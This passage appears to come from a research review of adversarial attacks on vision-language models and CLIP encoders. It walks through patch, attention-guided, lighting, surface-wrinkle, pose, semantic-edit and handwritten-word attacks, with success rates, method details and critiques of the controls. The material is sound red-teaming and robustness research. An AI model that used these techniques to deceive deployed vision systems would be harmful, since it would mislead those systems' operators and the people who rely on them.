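The only success rate reported is 81% with 150 queries, compared with 69% with 300 queries for noise over the whole image. The paper doesn't specify the model or images used in this comparison. The figure of 150 queries also doesn't fit the stated settings. Ranking the cells takes 50 queries, including one for the original answer, and a single round of 200 trial changes needs at least 200 more. A full 100 rounds on one cell would need 20,000.

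HardPatch isn't strictly a patch attack either, because most of its experiments limit the change to 16/255. Four of 49 cells cover 8.2% of the image, so scaling the limit linearly by area gives an equivalent budget of about 1.3/255 for the whole image.

The controls are more informative. These are the similarities to the target text for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images, averaged over the three tasks:

| Change to the image | Similarity to the target text |
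|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Blanked cells, no noise | 0.46 |
| Optimised noise in one cell | 0.64 |
| Optimised noise in up to four cells, in random order | 0.72 |
| Optimised noise in up to four cells, most sensitive first | 0.87 |

Hiding parts of the picture has almost no effect on this measure, so the attack works through the pattern it adds. The choice of cells matters too, but about two thirds of the total rise occurs even when HardPatch takes the cells in random order.

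### What the sensitivity map misses

HardPatch blanks each cell separately, so its ranking leaves out the combined effects of several cells. If a picture has two dogs in different cells, the caption may still mention a dog when either cell is blanked. Both cells then get a low importance, although blanking them together would remove every mention of a dog from the caption. Testing all pairs of cells would take 1,176 queries per image, and testing all sets of four would take 211,876.

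Ai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that using more queries would be impractical. They also argue that the later search captures interactions, because the noise in each new cell builds on the noise already in the others. But this search covers only the cells that the ranking has selected, so if two cells matter only together and both rank low, the attack never reaches them.

Another weakness of the map is that it measures the effect of removing information, while the attack adds information. A patch of empty sky contains little that the answer depends on, but a pattern placed there could still draw the attention of tokens elsewhere. In the control that only blanked cells, LLaVA-1.5's answers kept an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals. The importance scores are therefore probably small in most cases, and a trivial change in wording may change how the cells rank.

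Black isn't a neutral replacement either. A black square hardly changes a night scene, but on snow it looks like a new object.

Ai and colleagues found that different VLMs were sensitive to different cells of the same image. Sensitive cells also vary from one image to the next, and the attack needed more queries and worked less well when it used the same patches for every image.

### Whether attention predicts vulnerability

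An attacker could instead use the attention weights of an open model to find the sensitive regions, without querying the target. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* with an attack called SAGA. They have the open model Qwen3-VL-8B caption the image, and record the attention from the generated words to each square of the image. Attention inside a vision encoder, by contrast, runs between the squares themselves.

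SAGA then works through ten stages. The first uses the 10% of squares with the most attention, the second uses the top 20%, and so on until the last stage includes the whole image. At each stage, SAGA picks three regions with high attention and little overlap, and spends ten steps on each. The steps raise the similarity between the image and a target caption on three surrogate CLIP models. No pixel may change by more than 16/255. SAGA therefore restricts the order in which it changes regions, but it can eventually change pixels anywhere in the image.

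Kwak and colleagues attacked 1,000 images and tested them on ten VLMs. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the new caption and the target above 0.5. Success ranged from 25% on Gemma-3-4B to 68% on GPT-4.1, with 52% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 42% on GPT-5 mini. On all ten models, SAGA did better than M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two earlier methods that choose regions at random. The size of its lead is less certain on GPT-5 mini because M-Attack's reported success there is 35% at the 0.5 threshold but 24% at the 0.3 threshold, and lowering the threshold can't reduce the success rate for the same captions.

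To find out whether attention was the reason for SAGA's success, Kwak and colleagues changed the regions and kept the schedule:

| Regions the attack works on | Success on Gemini-2.5-Flash (%) | Success on Qwen3-VL-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Random | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Low attention | 46.2 | 60.5 |
| Better of M-Attack and FOA-Attack | 36 | 62 |

Attention predicts vulnerability, but only weakly. Attacking high-attention regions worked better than attacking random ones by 4.6 points on Gemini and 1.9 on Qwen, and the Qwen difference is small enough to be chance. On Gemini, even the low-attention version was ten points ahead of the earlier attacks, so most of SAGA's advantage on that model must come from something other than attention, probably the schedule. The gaps might be larger for an attack confined to its first region, since SAGA by default gradually expands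 to the whole image.

Attacking only one region doesn't work well, however. A version of SAGA that used all its steps on a single high-attention region succeeded on only 31% of images for Gemini, far fewer than the version with random regions. Across four models, the average success rate fell from 49% to 35%.

Kwak and colleagues explain this with the softmax function. Attention weights add up to 1, so when an attack lowers the attention on one region, the rest must rise. If the scores elsewhere stay the same, a region R with average attention ā_R gains

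$$\bar{a}'_R - \bar{a}_R \approx \bar{a}_R \cdot \frac{\Delta}{1 - m}$$

where m is the attacked region's original share of the attention and Δ is the amount it loses. If that share falls from 40% to 20%, every other region's attention grows by a third. A region with 30% rises to 40%, and one with 3% rises only to 4%. The model thus turns to the next most prominent part of the picture, which may still contain enough to give the right answer.

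They measured something close to this case on Qwen3-VL-8B. When attention on the top 10% of squares halved, the next 10% gained about two and a half times as much attention per square as the remaining 80%. Across images, though, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was only 0.41, so the formula accounts for about a sixth of the variation.

### Hiding one region from the model

VIP, the attack by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, targets a VLM's attention instead of using it as a guide. To protect privacy, it tries to stop the model from detecting an object in a chosen region while still letting it describe the rest of the picture. The region determines which tokens the attack suppresses, but the perturbation may change pixels anywhere, and the main experiments set no limit on its size.

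The loss sums the attention from all tokens to the region's tokens and the length of the region's value vectors, over the first layers of the vision encoder. Lowering the attention reduces the weight other tokens place on the region's value vectors, and shortening those vectors further reduces the information the region contributes.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and asked each model whether the object in the region was there. All three models had found every object before the attack. Afterwards, they still found this share of them:

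| Version of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | InstructBLIP (%) | BLIP-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 7.0 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| Values only | 58.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Both | 1.7 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Both, with a limit of 20/255 | not tested | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Both, with a limit of 51/255 | not tested | 7.9 | 12.2 |

On InstructBLIP, the attack hid more objects with a limit of 51/255 than with no limit. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe, so the unlimited search evidently missed some perturbations that would have worked.

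The results show that information about an object reaches the answer partly through attention in the encoder, and that blocking this attention can be enough to hide the object. They are weaker evidence that the attack affects only the chosen region. The regions covered 62% to 63% of the image on average, so there was often little else to describe. A model that answered "no" to every question would also appear to have missed every object. The captions before and after the attack had an average similarity of 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 for the other two models. Captions of the same images with the object cut out would show whether such low values are to be expected when the main object disappears.

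The attack also depends on each token still representing its own square of the picture. For BLIP-2, when the loss covered the first 32 layers instead of the first 24, the share of objects the model still found rose from 6.1% to 65.4%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, where each token mixes information from many squares. An attention map from those layers may therefore be a poor guide to which part of the picture the model relies on.

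## Changes in lighting, surface shape and viewpoint

A patch attack searches over thousands of colour values, but a lighting attack may search over only nine or twelve numbers, such as a lamp's position and brightness. Software then renders the new image from these settings. Researchers use such attacks to test models against changes that might occur in real photographs, such as different lighting, a bent surface or a rotated object.

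### Searching a few settings without gradients

With few settings, an attacker can simply try many of them. Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers. Their attack only rotates and shifts a photograph, so it has three parameters: an angle and two distances. A grid search, which tries every combination of evenly spaced values, fooled the classifiers more often than a gradient method did. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle and distances vary, and a gradient method climbs only the nearest one. Suppose that a model errs once the loss exceeds 1:

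| Angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

A gradient method that starts at 0° gets stuck at about 5°, while a grid search over six angles finds the error at 25°. Pixel attacks seem to get stuck less often, as the results of PGD restarts by Mądry and colleagues suggest.

Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 tries for three parameters but a billion for nine. Attacks with more parameters therefore use searches that concentrate on promising settings. A genetic algorithm starts with random candidates, keeps those that do the most damage, combines their settings and changes a few of the settings at random. If one candidate has a damaging position and another has a damaging colour, some of their combinations will have both.

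Such searches also work when the attacker can't easily compute a gradient. Some lighting and pose attacks create their images with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise over many steps. A gradient through all those steps takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, partly because the process involves chance. The attacks on photographs described below need nothing from the CLIP-type model except its probabilities for the possible labels.

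### Relighting a photograph

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, place three imaginary lamps in a photograph. Each has a position, a brightness I between 0.5 and 1, and a radius r between 10 and 50, which makes 12 numbers in all. The light from one lamp at a distance D is

$$F = I \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2r^2}\right)$$

The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which served as a comparison for XSPA, adds up the light from three lamps and passes the result to IC-Light, a diffusion model that redraws a photograph under new lighting. For example, a lamp with a brightness of 0.8 and a radius of 40 contributes 0.49 at a distance of 40 and 0.11 at a distance of 80.

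ITA searches with CMA-ES, a method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. In each round, it draws 20 sets of lamps, moves the centre of the distribution towards the most damaging sets, and stretches the distribution in the directions where they lie. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, so it may relight one photograph 4,000 times. Penalties discourage large visible differences from the original photograph and lamps that are too close together.

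Liu and colleagues also relit the photographs with random lamps, without a search. On OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 97% to 71% with random lamps and to 46% with the search, so random relighting alone caused about half of the loss. The attack succeeded most often with two lamps. Adding a third can weaken it because each lamp must have a brightness of at least 0.5, so the search can't switch the extra one off.

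### Projecting a coloured triangle

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use a single triangle of coloured light instead. They call the attack MSLA. To make sure that the three corners form a valid triangle, they place them on a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r:

$$x_i = x + r\sin\phi_i, \qquad y_i = y + r\cos\phi_i$$

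The attack has nine parameters: the centre's two coordinates, the radius, three angles φ and three colour values. The radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square image. Inside the triangle, the attack blends the original colours about equally with the new colour.

A genetic algorithm searches for triangles that lower the probability of the correct label and spread the remaining probability over many wrong labels. It evolves 50 candidates for up to 200 generations, stopping as soon as the model's top answer is wrong.

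In the digital test, accuracy fell to 29% on OpenCLIP and 11% on OpenAI's CLIP. Zhao and colleagues report no results for random triangles, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the search. Some of the errors may be reasonable descriptions of the altered picture. The attacked models classified a swan and a bed as kites and a tyre as a pink umbrella, and a bright triangle looks somewhat like a kite or an umbrella. Both are among the classifiers' 80 possible labels.

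The digital attack may also choose any colour, including black. Blending with black darkens the picture, which a torch can't do because it only adds light. The physical tests avoid this problem by using a real torch. Zhao and colleagues measured the colour of a plastic sheet through the camera and gave that colour to the search. They then held the sheet and a paper stencil in front of the torch, filmed each lit object for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod, and calculated the share of video frames that the model misclassified.

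The physical attack worked better on EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than on OpenAI's CLIP. In the digital tests, OpenAI's CLIP had been the most vulnerable encoder and EVA-CLIP the least. An encoder's weakness to a drawn triangle may therefore be a poor predictor of its weakness to a projected one. For captioning and question answering, Zhao and colleagues present selected frames on which the attack worked, including one where a model mistook a backpack for a vase. These frames show that such errors can happen in the physical world, but not how often they do.

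*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* tests agents that follow written instructions to navigate a building. The attack controls only the indoor lighting, either keeping it at one level for the whole route or switching the lights on or off at critical moments. Both versions made the two tested models fail more often and take less efficient routes. An agent can go wrong at any step of a route, so a brief change of light can have consequences that a test on single photographs would miss.

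### Wrinkling the image

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, distort a photograph as though it were printed on a crumpled surface. They first compute a height for each point of the image by adding large, medium and small wrinkles. At each of these scales s, the height is a sum over several randomly placed centres:

$$z_s(u,v) = \sum_k a_s \cdot \phi_s(d_k) \cdot e^{-\lambda_s d_k}$$

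Here d_k is the distance from the point (u, v) to centre k, a_s is the strength, φ_s is a wave and λ_s determines how fast the wave fades. If the wave is sin(2πd), the strength is 0.6 and λ is 2, the height is 0.29 at a distance of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.2, zero at 0.5 and −0.11 at 0.6. The full field z has between 12 and 18 such centres.

The slope of this field determines where each point takes its colour from:

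$$\hat{u} = u + \gamma_u\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad \hat{v} = v + \gamma_v\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}$$

If γ_u is 0.5 and the slope to the right is 4, the point takes its colour from a position two units to its right. That position usually lies between pixels, so the method mixes the colours of the four nearest pixels according to their distance. Points where the surface is flat keep their colour, and the image stretches or compresses where the slope changes.

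The attack then multiplies the image by a brightness map:

$$L = b + \beta\hat{z}$$

Here ẑ is the height rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The base b lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and β between 0.2 and 0.4. At the middle of both ranges, the lowest points keep 60% of their brightness and the highest 90%. The attack therefore darkens most pictures considerably, although Hu and colleagues describe the change as mild. In their tests, they switch the different sizes of wrinkle on and off but not the brightness map, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from darkening. Small wrinkles usually did more damage on their own than medium or large ones.

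A genetic algorithm with eight candidates searches these settings, and it may test up to 350 images per photograph. It scores each candidate by one of two rules:

$$F = \begin{cases} 0.7\,S_{adv} + 0.3\,S_{sim} & \text{if the model is still right} \\ 1 + \eta\,S_{sim} & \text{if the model is wrong} \end{cases}$$

S_adv rises as the correct label becomes less probable, and S_sim measures similarity to the original. Both lie between 0 and 1. A candidate with S_adv = 0.9 and S_sim = 0.8 that doesn't fool the model scores 0.87, while one that does fool it scores at least 1, however distorted it looks. The search therefore prioritizes causing an error over limiting visible distortion.

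### How much the search adds

These attacks used 300 COCO images and the same four encoders, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy (%):

| Encoder | No change | ITA: random / searched | Wrinkles: random / searched | MSLA: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 / 46 | 52 / 43 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 / 64 | 68 / 58 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 / 84 | 75 / 66 | 36 |
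| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 / 51 | 53 / 42 | 11 |

Hu and colleagues don't define "random", but they follow the test procedure for ITA, where it means settings drawn without any search. If it means the same here, random wrinkles account for 72% to 83% of the lost accuracy, and the search lowers accuracy by only another 9 to 11 percentage points. The main finding would then be that these encoders handle strong wrinkles badly, not that an attacker can find especially harmful ones.

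On OpenCLIP, accuracy is 52% after one random set of wrinkles and 43% after up to 350 tries, a surprisingly small gap. If every photograph were equally easy to fool, a second random try would already lower accuracy to about 28%. So either some photographs fail under almost any wrinkle and others under almost none, or "random" means something else, such as a shorter search. Taking the best of 350 random draws would be a useful further control. Because the wrinkle centres are random in every try, it would show how much the genetic algorithm adds to the effect of trying many times.

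Researchers then gave the altered images to VLMs. GPT-4 judged the share of correct answers (%):

| VLM | No change | ITA: random / searched | Wrinkles: random / searched | MSLA: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 / 48 | 55 / 45 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 / 43 | 47 / 40 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 / 19 | 20 / 14 | 3 |
| BLIP-2 | 54 | 51 / 33 | 32 / 28 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 / 44 | 45 / 41 | 15 |

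Wrinkles found by search lower scores by 4 to 10 points more than random wrinkles do. Search makes a bigger difference for relighting: random lighting lowers OpenFlamingo's score by 5 points, while lighting found by search lowers it by 26, even though the search never used a question or an answer.

Captions also got worse. With searched wrinkles, LLaVA-1.5's consistency score fell from 78.6 to 54.5 and OpenFlamingo's from 70.2 to 30.2. LLaVA-1.6's score fell from 72.1 on the original images to 54.5 with random wrinkles, nearly as low as the 53.2 with searched ones. The images came from attacks on the same type of encoder that each VLM uses, so these results again provide little evidence about unfamiliar encoders.

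### Turning an object

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for poses in which a VLM fails to recognise an object. The attack has six parameters: three rotation angles, two shifts and a size. It needs only one photograph. Software cuts out the object, fills the hole in the background, estimates the object's 3D shape and renders it in a new pose. A diffusion model then puts the object back into the scene and adds suitable shadows.

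The search uses CMA-ES for about 15 rounds. In each round it takes the ten most damaging images and keeps the five that look most natural. The result is a distribution of harmful poses, with the pose at its centre as the main candidate. Ruan and colleagues compared this pose with averages over ten random poses and ten drawn from the distribution:

| Model and task | Original (%) | Random poses (%) | Poses from the distribution (%) | Central pose (%) |
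|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, classification | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, classification | 96.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o, questions | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

In classification, the search has a much larger effect than it did for wrinkles, lowering OpenCLIP's accuracy by another 45 points. But poses drawn from around the centre are far less harmful than the centre itself, so the worst failures seem to occur in a small range of poses. In question answering, random poses cause most of the damage. The search adds 2.5 points to the drop for LLaVA-1.5 and 6 for GPT-4o, which Ruan and colleagues attacked by transfer from OpenAI's CLIP. It matters more for GPT-4o's captions on COCO, whose CIDEr score fell from 51.2 to 36.5 with random poses and to 20.3 with the central pose.

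Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may resist changes in lighting slightly better, but their four encoders came from different projects, so differences in training could also explain the pattern. The two OpenCLIP models have almost the same losses, although one has 2.5 billion parameters and the other 149 million.

Random and searched poses pass through the same software, so errors in the 3D reconstruction may cause some of the damage in both cases. Rebuilding each object in its original pose would measure this effect. Ruan and colleagues instead reproduced the poses with 12 real objects and filmed them, producing 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP correctly classified all the ordinary photographs of these objects, none of the generated images and 51.3% of the frames. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 83.3% for the ordinary photographs, 25.0% for the generated images and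 33.6% for the frames.

The real poses cause errors without any generated image, although the digital test overstates the problem for OpenCLIP. The sample is smaller than it looks because frames of the same object are nearly identical. Testing the real objects in random poses would show how much the search contributed.

Ruan and colleagues collected 215 difficult images, both generated and real, into a test called MM3DTBench. Most of the 13 VLMs they tried answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and Claude 3 scored 30%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

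### How natural the images look

The wrinkle attack measures similarity with two scores. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained network computes from them. Hu and colleagues combine them, giving LPIPS the greater weight:

$$S_{sim} = 0.3 \cdot \mathrm{SSIM} + 0.7 \cdot (1 - \mathrm{LPIPS})$$

Both scores measure how close an image is to the original, not how natural it looks. A photograph of the same room at night would get a low score even though it looks natural. A faint pattern that no lamp could cast might get a high score. When Hu and colleagues gave S_sim more weight in the search, GPT-4o rated the images as less natural and the attack succeeded more often. Both results are the opposite of what a larger penalty for visible change should produce.

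Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate images on a four-point scale for how natural they looked, whether the light was physically consistent and how likely it was that someone had manipulated them:

| Images | Rating across the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Originals | 3.65 |
| ITA, random lamps | 2.24 to 2.56 |
| ITA, searched lamps | 2.11 to 2.17 |
| Natural Light Attack | 2.07 to 2.32 |
| Shadow Attack | 1.78 to 2.11 |

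Relit photographs lose more than a point in GPT-4o's naturalness rating even when no search is used to choose the lighting. XSPA's faint X never scored below 2.71, so GPT-4o apparently found two lines drawn across a picture more natural than new lighting. Random wrinkles had the highest rating of the attacks that Hu and colleagues compared, but the lowest accuracy came from other images.

Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network to judge naturalness, using 120,000 images that GPT-4o had rated and volunteers had checked. When the search used this network, GPT-4o's ratings rose from 1.60 to 2.52 for realism and from 1.39 to 2.57 for physical plausibility, but stayed low. The more natural images fooled OpenCLIP slightly less often, as its average accuracy on poses from the distribution rose from 48.6% to 54.0%.

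### Whether a camera would meet these changes

An image can look natural and still show something that rarely happens. The wrinkle attack bends the entire photograph, including the sky and the background, which could happen to a poster or a printed picture but not to an ordinary street. Its height formula depends only on the distance from each centre, so it produces circular ripples, whereas folds in cloth usually form long lines. The attack also sets brightness by height, although the brightness of a real matt surface depends on how far it tilts towards the light.

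The size of the distortion is hard to judge as well. Hu and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for γ, but γ only multiplies the slope, which also depends on the frequency and decay of the waves. They describe the ranges for frequency and decay only as preset, so a reader can't convert the settings into a number of pixels. They don't compare the distortion with photographs of real wrinkled surfaces.

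ITA's lamp settings also lack a clear physical meaning, since a brightness of 0.5 or a radius of 50 doesn't correspond to a particular bulb at a known distance. IC-Light learned from images how light usually looks, so its pictures stay within familiar limits but aren't necessarily physically exact. Zhao and colleagues measured their colours through the camera, but most rooms don't contain a sharp triangle of coloured light. The limits in the pose attack keep the object recognisable to people, but they don't ensure that people often see it in that pose.

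Results with random settings estimate everyday errors better than worst-case results do, but only if each setting is sampled about as often as it occurs in real photographs. Sampling angles uniformly makes an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, if the limits allow both. A model could therefore lose a third of its accuracy under random poses and still do well on ordinary traffic photographs.

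## Edits to what an image shows or says

Semantic edits, such as recolouring an object, swapping it for another, moving it or adding a written word, can change the correct answer as well as the model's answer. For example, "bus" is still the correct label after a picture of a bus is rotated, but not after an editor turns the bus into a tram.

### Keeping track of the right answer

Suppose that an editor turns a red car blue, and a VLM answers two questions about the picture:

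| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What vehicle is this? | Car | Car | Anything other than "car" |
| What colour is it? | Red | Blue | "Red", or any other colour except blue |

The edit preserves the label for the question about the vehicle, so a new answer is an error. For the question about colour, the old answer is an error and a new one may be right. Write T(x) for the edited image, q for the question and y*(x, q) for the right answer. The model errs on the edited image if

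$$f(T(x), q) \neq y^*(T(x), q)$$

Studies of attacks with faint noise can keep the original answer as the standard and count every changed answer as a success. If an edit turns a red car blue, however, the correct answer to a question about its colour also changes, so this scoring counts correct answers as successful attacks and misses the model's errors. If a model answers "blue" for 90 of 100 such cars and "red" for the other ten, the attack's measured success rate is 90%, although the model was wrong only ten times.

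A colour edit can also affect questions that don't mention colour. A lemon painted green looks like a lime, so "What fruit is this?" no longer has a clearly correct answer. Someone has to check each combination of edit and question.

The problem was smaller for the early semantic attacks, which targeted image classifiers with one fixed task. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues used generative models that alter attributes of a face, such as glasses, and searched for settings that fooled a classifier. In 2020, Bhattad and colleagues introduced attacks that recolour a photograph or change its texture.

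### Changing one thing with a generative editor

*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Is the chair made of wood?". GPT-4o changes one element of the question, for example "wood" to "metal". A segmentation program then outlines the chair, and an image editor repaints the outlined area to match the new question.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to 12,647 questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs. Of these, 2,800 concern an attribute (colour or material), 4,902 an object, and 4,945 a relation, such as whether a person is riding a horse or feeding it. After checking the results by hand, they discarded fewer than 1% of the rewritten questions but about 10% of the edited images, because the edit had failed or had changed other parts of the picture.

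Swapping an object produces a counterfactual pair, two images that differ in one respect and have different right answers to the same question. If one image contains a dog and the other a cat in the same place, the answers to "Is there a dog in this picture?" are yes and no. Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right guards against guessing, because a model that always answers yes gets one image in each pair right but never both.

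Wang and colleagues use their edits to find where a VLM processes the changed content, not to measure lost accuracy. They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly on the original image and differently on the edited one. When an edit reverses the correct answer, the model's changed answer is right, so counting these cases as successful attacks would be a mistake.

Questions with the answer "no" need extra care. In one published example, the question is "Is the shirt blue?", the shirt is black, and the rewritten question is "Is the shirt black?". An editor that followed this text literally would leave the shirt unchanged. Painting the shirt green would change the picture, but the answer to the original question would still be "no".

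To trace the effect of an edit, Wang and colleagues run the model on both images. They then copy the internal vectors for the changed part from the original run into the edited run, one layer at a time, and measure how far the score of the original answer recovers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{edited}}$$

If the score is 2 on the edited image and 5 after the copy, that layer has a gain of 3. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP matched objects in the picture to the question mostly in layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations mostly in layers 9 to 15. Without edits, both models answered 77% to 79% of the attribute questions correctly, compared with 93% of the object questions. A study that compares colour edits with object edits should therefore report the drop from each baseline as well as the final accuracy.

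In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) test segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. They avoid new labels by choosing this task, because most edits don't change the correct categories. A blue bus covers the same pixels as a red one, so the old labels still apply. If the editor moves or resizes the bus, its outline changes in a known way.

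In Yin and colleagues' pipeline, LLaVA describes a photograph and a language model changes one attribute in the description. A diffusion model then works backwards from the photograph to a noise pattern that would roughly reproduce it, and removes the noise guided by the new description. Without further limits, changing an object's colour also slightly altered its surroundings, which they call "edits leakage". They reduce it by tying the edit to the object's outline.

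Yin and colleagues tested 13 segmentation models. Open-vocabulary models, which can recognise categories beyond a fixed list, were no more robust than conventional ones when objects changed size or position, despite having stronger networks and much more training data.

Before scoring the models, the pipeline discards low-quality images and uses another segmentation model to exclude regions where the edit seems to have gone wrong. This segmentation filter may also remove correctly edited regions that are difficult, which would make the tested models look more robust than they are.

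### Searching for an edit that causes an error

These studies apply an edit whether or not it fools the model. An attacker can instead steer the image generator towards errors. At each step t, a diffusion model estimates a direction s(x_t, t) in which the noisy picture x_t becomes more like a real one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, add a pull towards the attacker's goal:

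$$s^{adv}(x_t, t) = s(x_t, t) - a\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla L_k(x_t)$$

Each L_k is a loss the attack is designed to lower, λ_k is its weight, and a is the overall strength of the attack. Suppose the model would raise one value by 0.5, the weighted gradients add up to 2, and a is 0.1. The combined direction is then 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. Following the combined direction still makes the picture more realistic, but it also lowers the losses.

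CloakDiff is designed to stop VLMs from inferring personal details from photographs that people post online. It uses three losses. The first pulls the picture's CLIP vector towards that of a different picture. The second disturbs the attention that links words in a caption to regions of the picture. The third preserves the layout by keeping the attention between regions close to the original.

CloakDiff uses the same kind of generator as semantic edits do, but its changes are meant to be invisible, so it is closer to a faint-noise attack than to an edit such as painting a car blue. In a final step, a second network hides the original photograph inside the altered one so that the owner can recover it later. The result is still supposed to look like the original.

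### Whether the meaning of an edit causes the error

If a diffusion model paints a car blue and a VLM then calls it a boat, the colour may not be the reason. The editor may have blurred the car's edges, or the search may have hidden a harmful pattern in the pixels. Control images can separate these causes. In this invented example, each row gives a model's accuracy on "What vehicle is this?":

| Picture | Accuracy (%) |
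|---|---|
| Original | 95 |
| Original, passed through the editor with no change requested | 92 |
| Blue car, no search | 90 |
| Blue car, with search | 55 |
| Blue car, with search, then compressed and resized | 84 |

The editor lowers the score by three points and the new colour by only two. The search lowers it by another 35, but compressing and resizing the pictures it produces restores 29 of these, so most of that drop came from fine pixel detail. Reporting only the first and fourth rows would wrongly suggest that the model can't handle blue cars.

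Re-encoding the image can't conclusively rule out hidden noise, because an attacker can design the noise to survive compression, for instance with expectation over transformation (EOT). A more direct test is to reproduce the visible edit without the generator, for example by using ordinary photo software to recolour the car in the shade the search found. If the error persists, the shade is a much more likely cause.

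People who check the image can confirm that the car is still a car and looks blue, which establishes the right answer, but they can't see a pattern designed to be invisible.

Wang and colleagues offer another kind of check. Using LLaVA's vision encoder, they compared the vector of each edited image with that of the original, and did the same for cruder changes. These are the average cosine similarities for three types of question:

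| Change to the image | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-SEAM edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mild random noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Whole picture redrawn by a diffusion model | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Region masked out | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The V-SEAM edits change the image's overall vector less than any alternative does, which suggests that they leave most of the scene intact. But a similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. A much smaller shift can reverse a CLIP label, so an artefact that moves the vector within that angle could easily change an answer.

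### Misleading words in the picture

The simplest semantic edit is a typographic attack, in which someone adds a misleading word to the scene, for instance on a sticky note next to an object. This takes only a pen, so there is no generator that could introduce hidden noise. As Lu, Yin and Huang recount in *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that such labels could override what a picture depicts when CLIP classifies it. In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues linked this to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts.

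*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) turned the idea into a large test set called ImageNet-T. A program writes the name of a wrong category on each of 50,000 ImageNet images, at the same eight positions and in the same font. It picks the category at random, so the test measures the effect of an arbitrary wrong word rather than the most harmful one.

For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, with 660 object labels and 206 words or phrases. The largest earlier dataset of this kind had 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words.

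Each photograph also comes in two altered versions. In one, the note's own colour covers the word. In the other, a computer font replaces the handwriting. The version without a word is a good control because the note still covers the same part of the picture. Most models identify about 98% to 99% of the objects in that version, so the note itself has little effect on accuracy.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models and 12 VLMs that generate text. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. In one example, a CLIP-type model shown a clock with the word "taxi" beside it gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%.

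On average, the handwritten words lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-type models by 26 percentage points and the computer-written ones by 36. The two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of the images for these models, and Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a good substitute for real ones. But when the outcomes differed, the computer-written word succeeded about nine times out of ten, so tests with computer-written words probably overstate the danger of handwriting for CLIP-type models. Larger notes lowered accuracy more.

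### How the encoder matters

Training data had a large effect. The following models all use the same network design, ViT-B/16, and differ in the image-text pairs from which they learned:

| Training data | Accuracy without a word (%) | With a handwritten word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, with a text-based filter | 98.4 | 91.8 |
| CommonPool, no filter | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 98.5 | 71.2 |
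| LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| OpenAI's own data | 97.6 | 39.7 |

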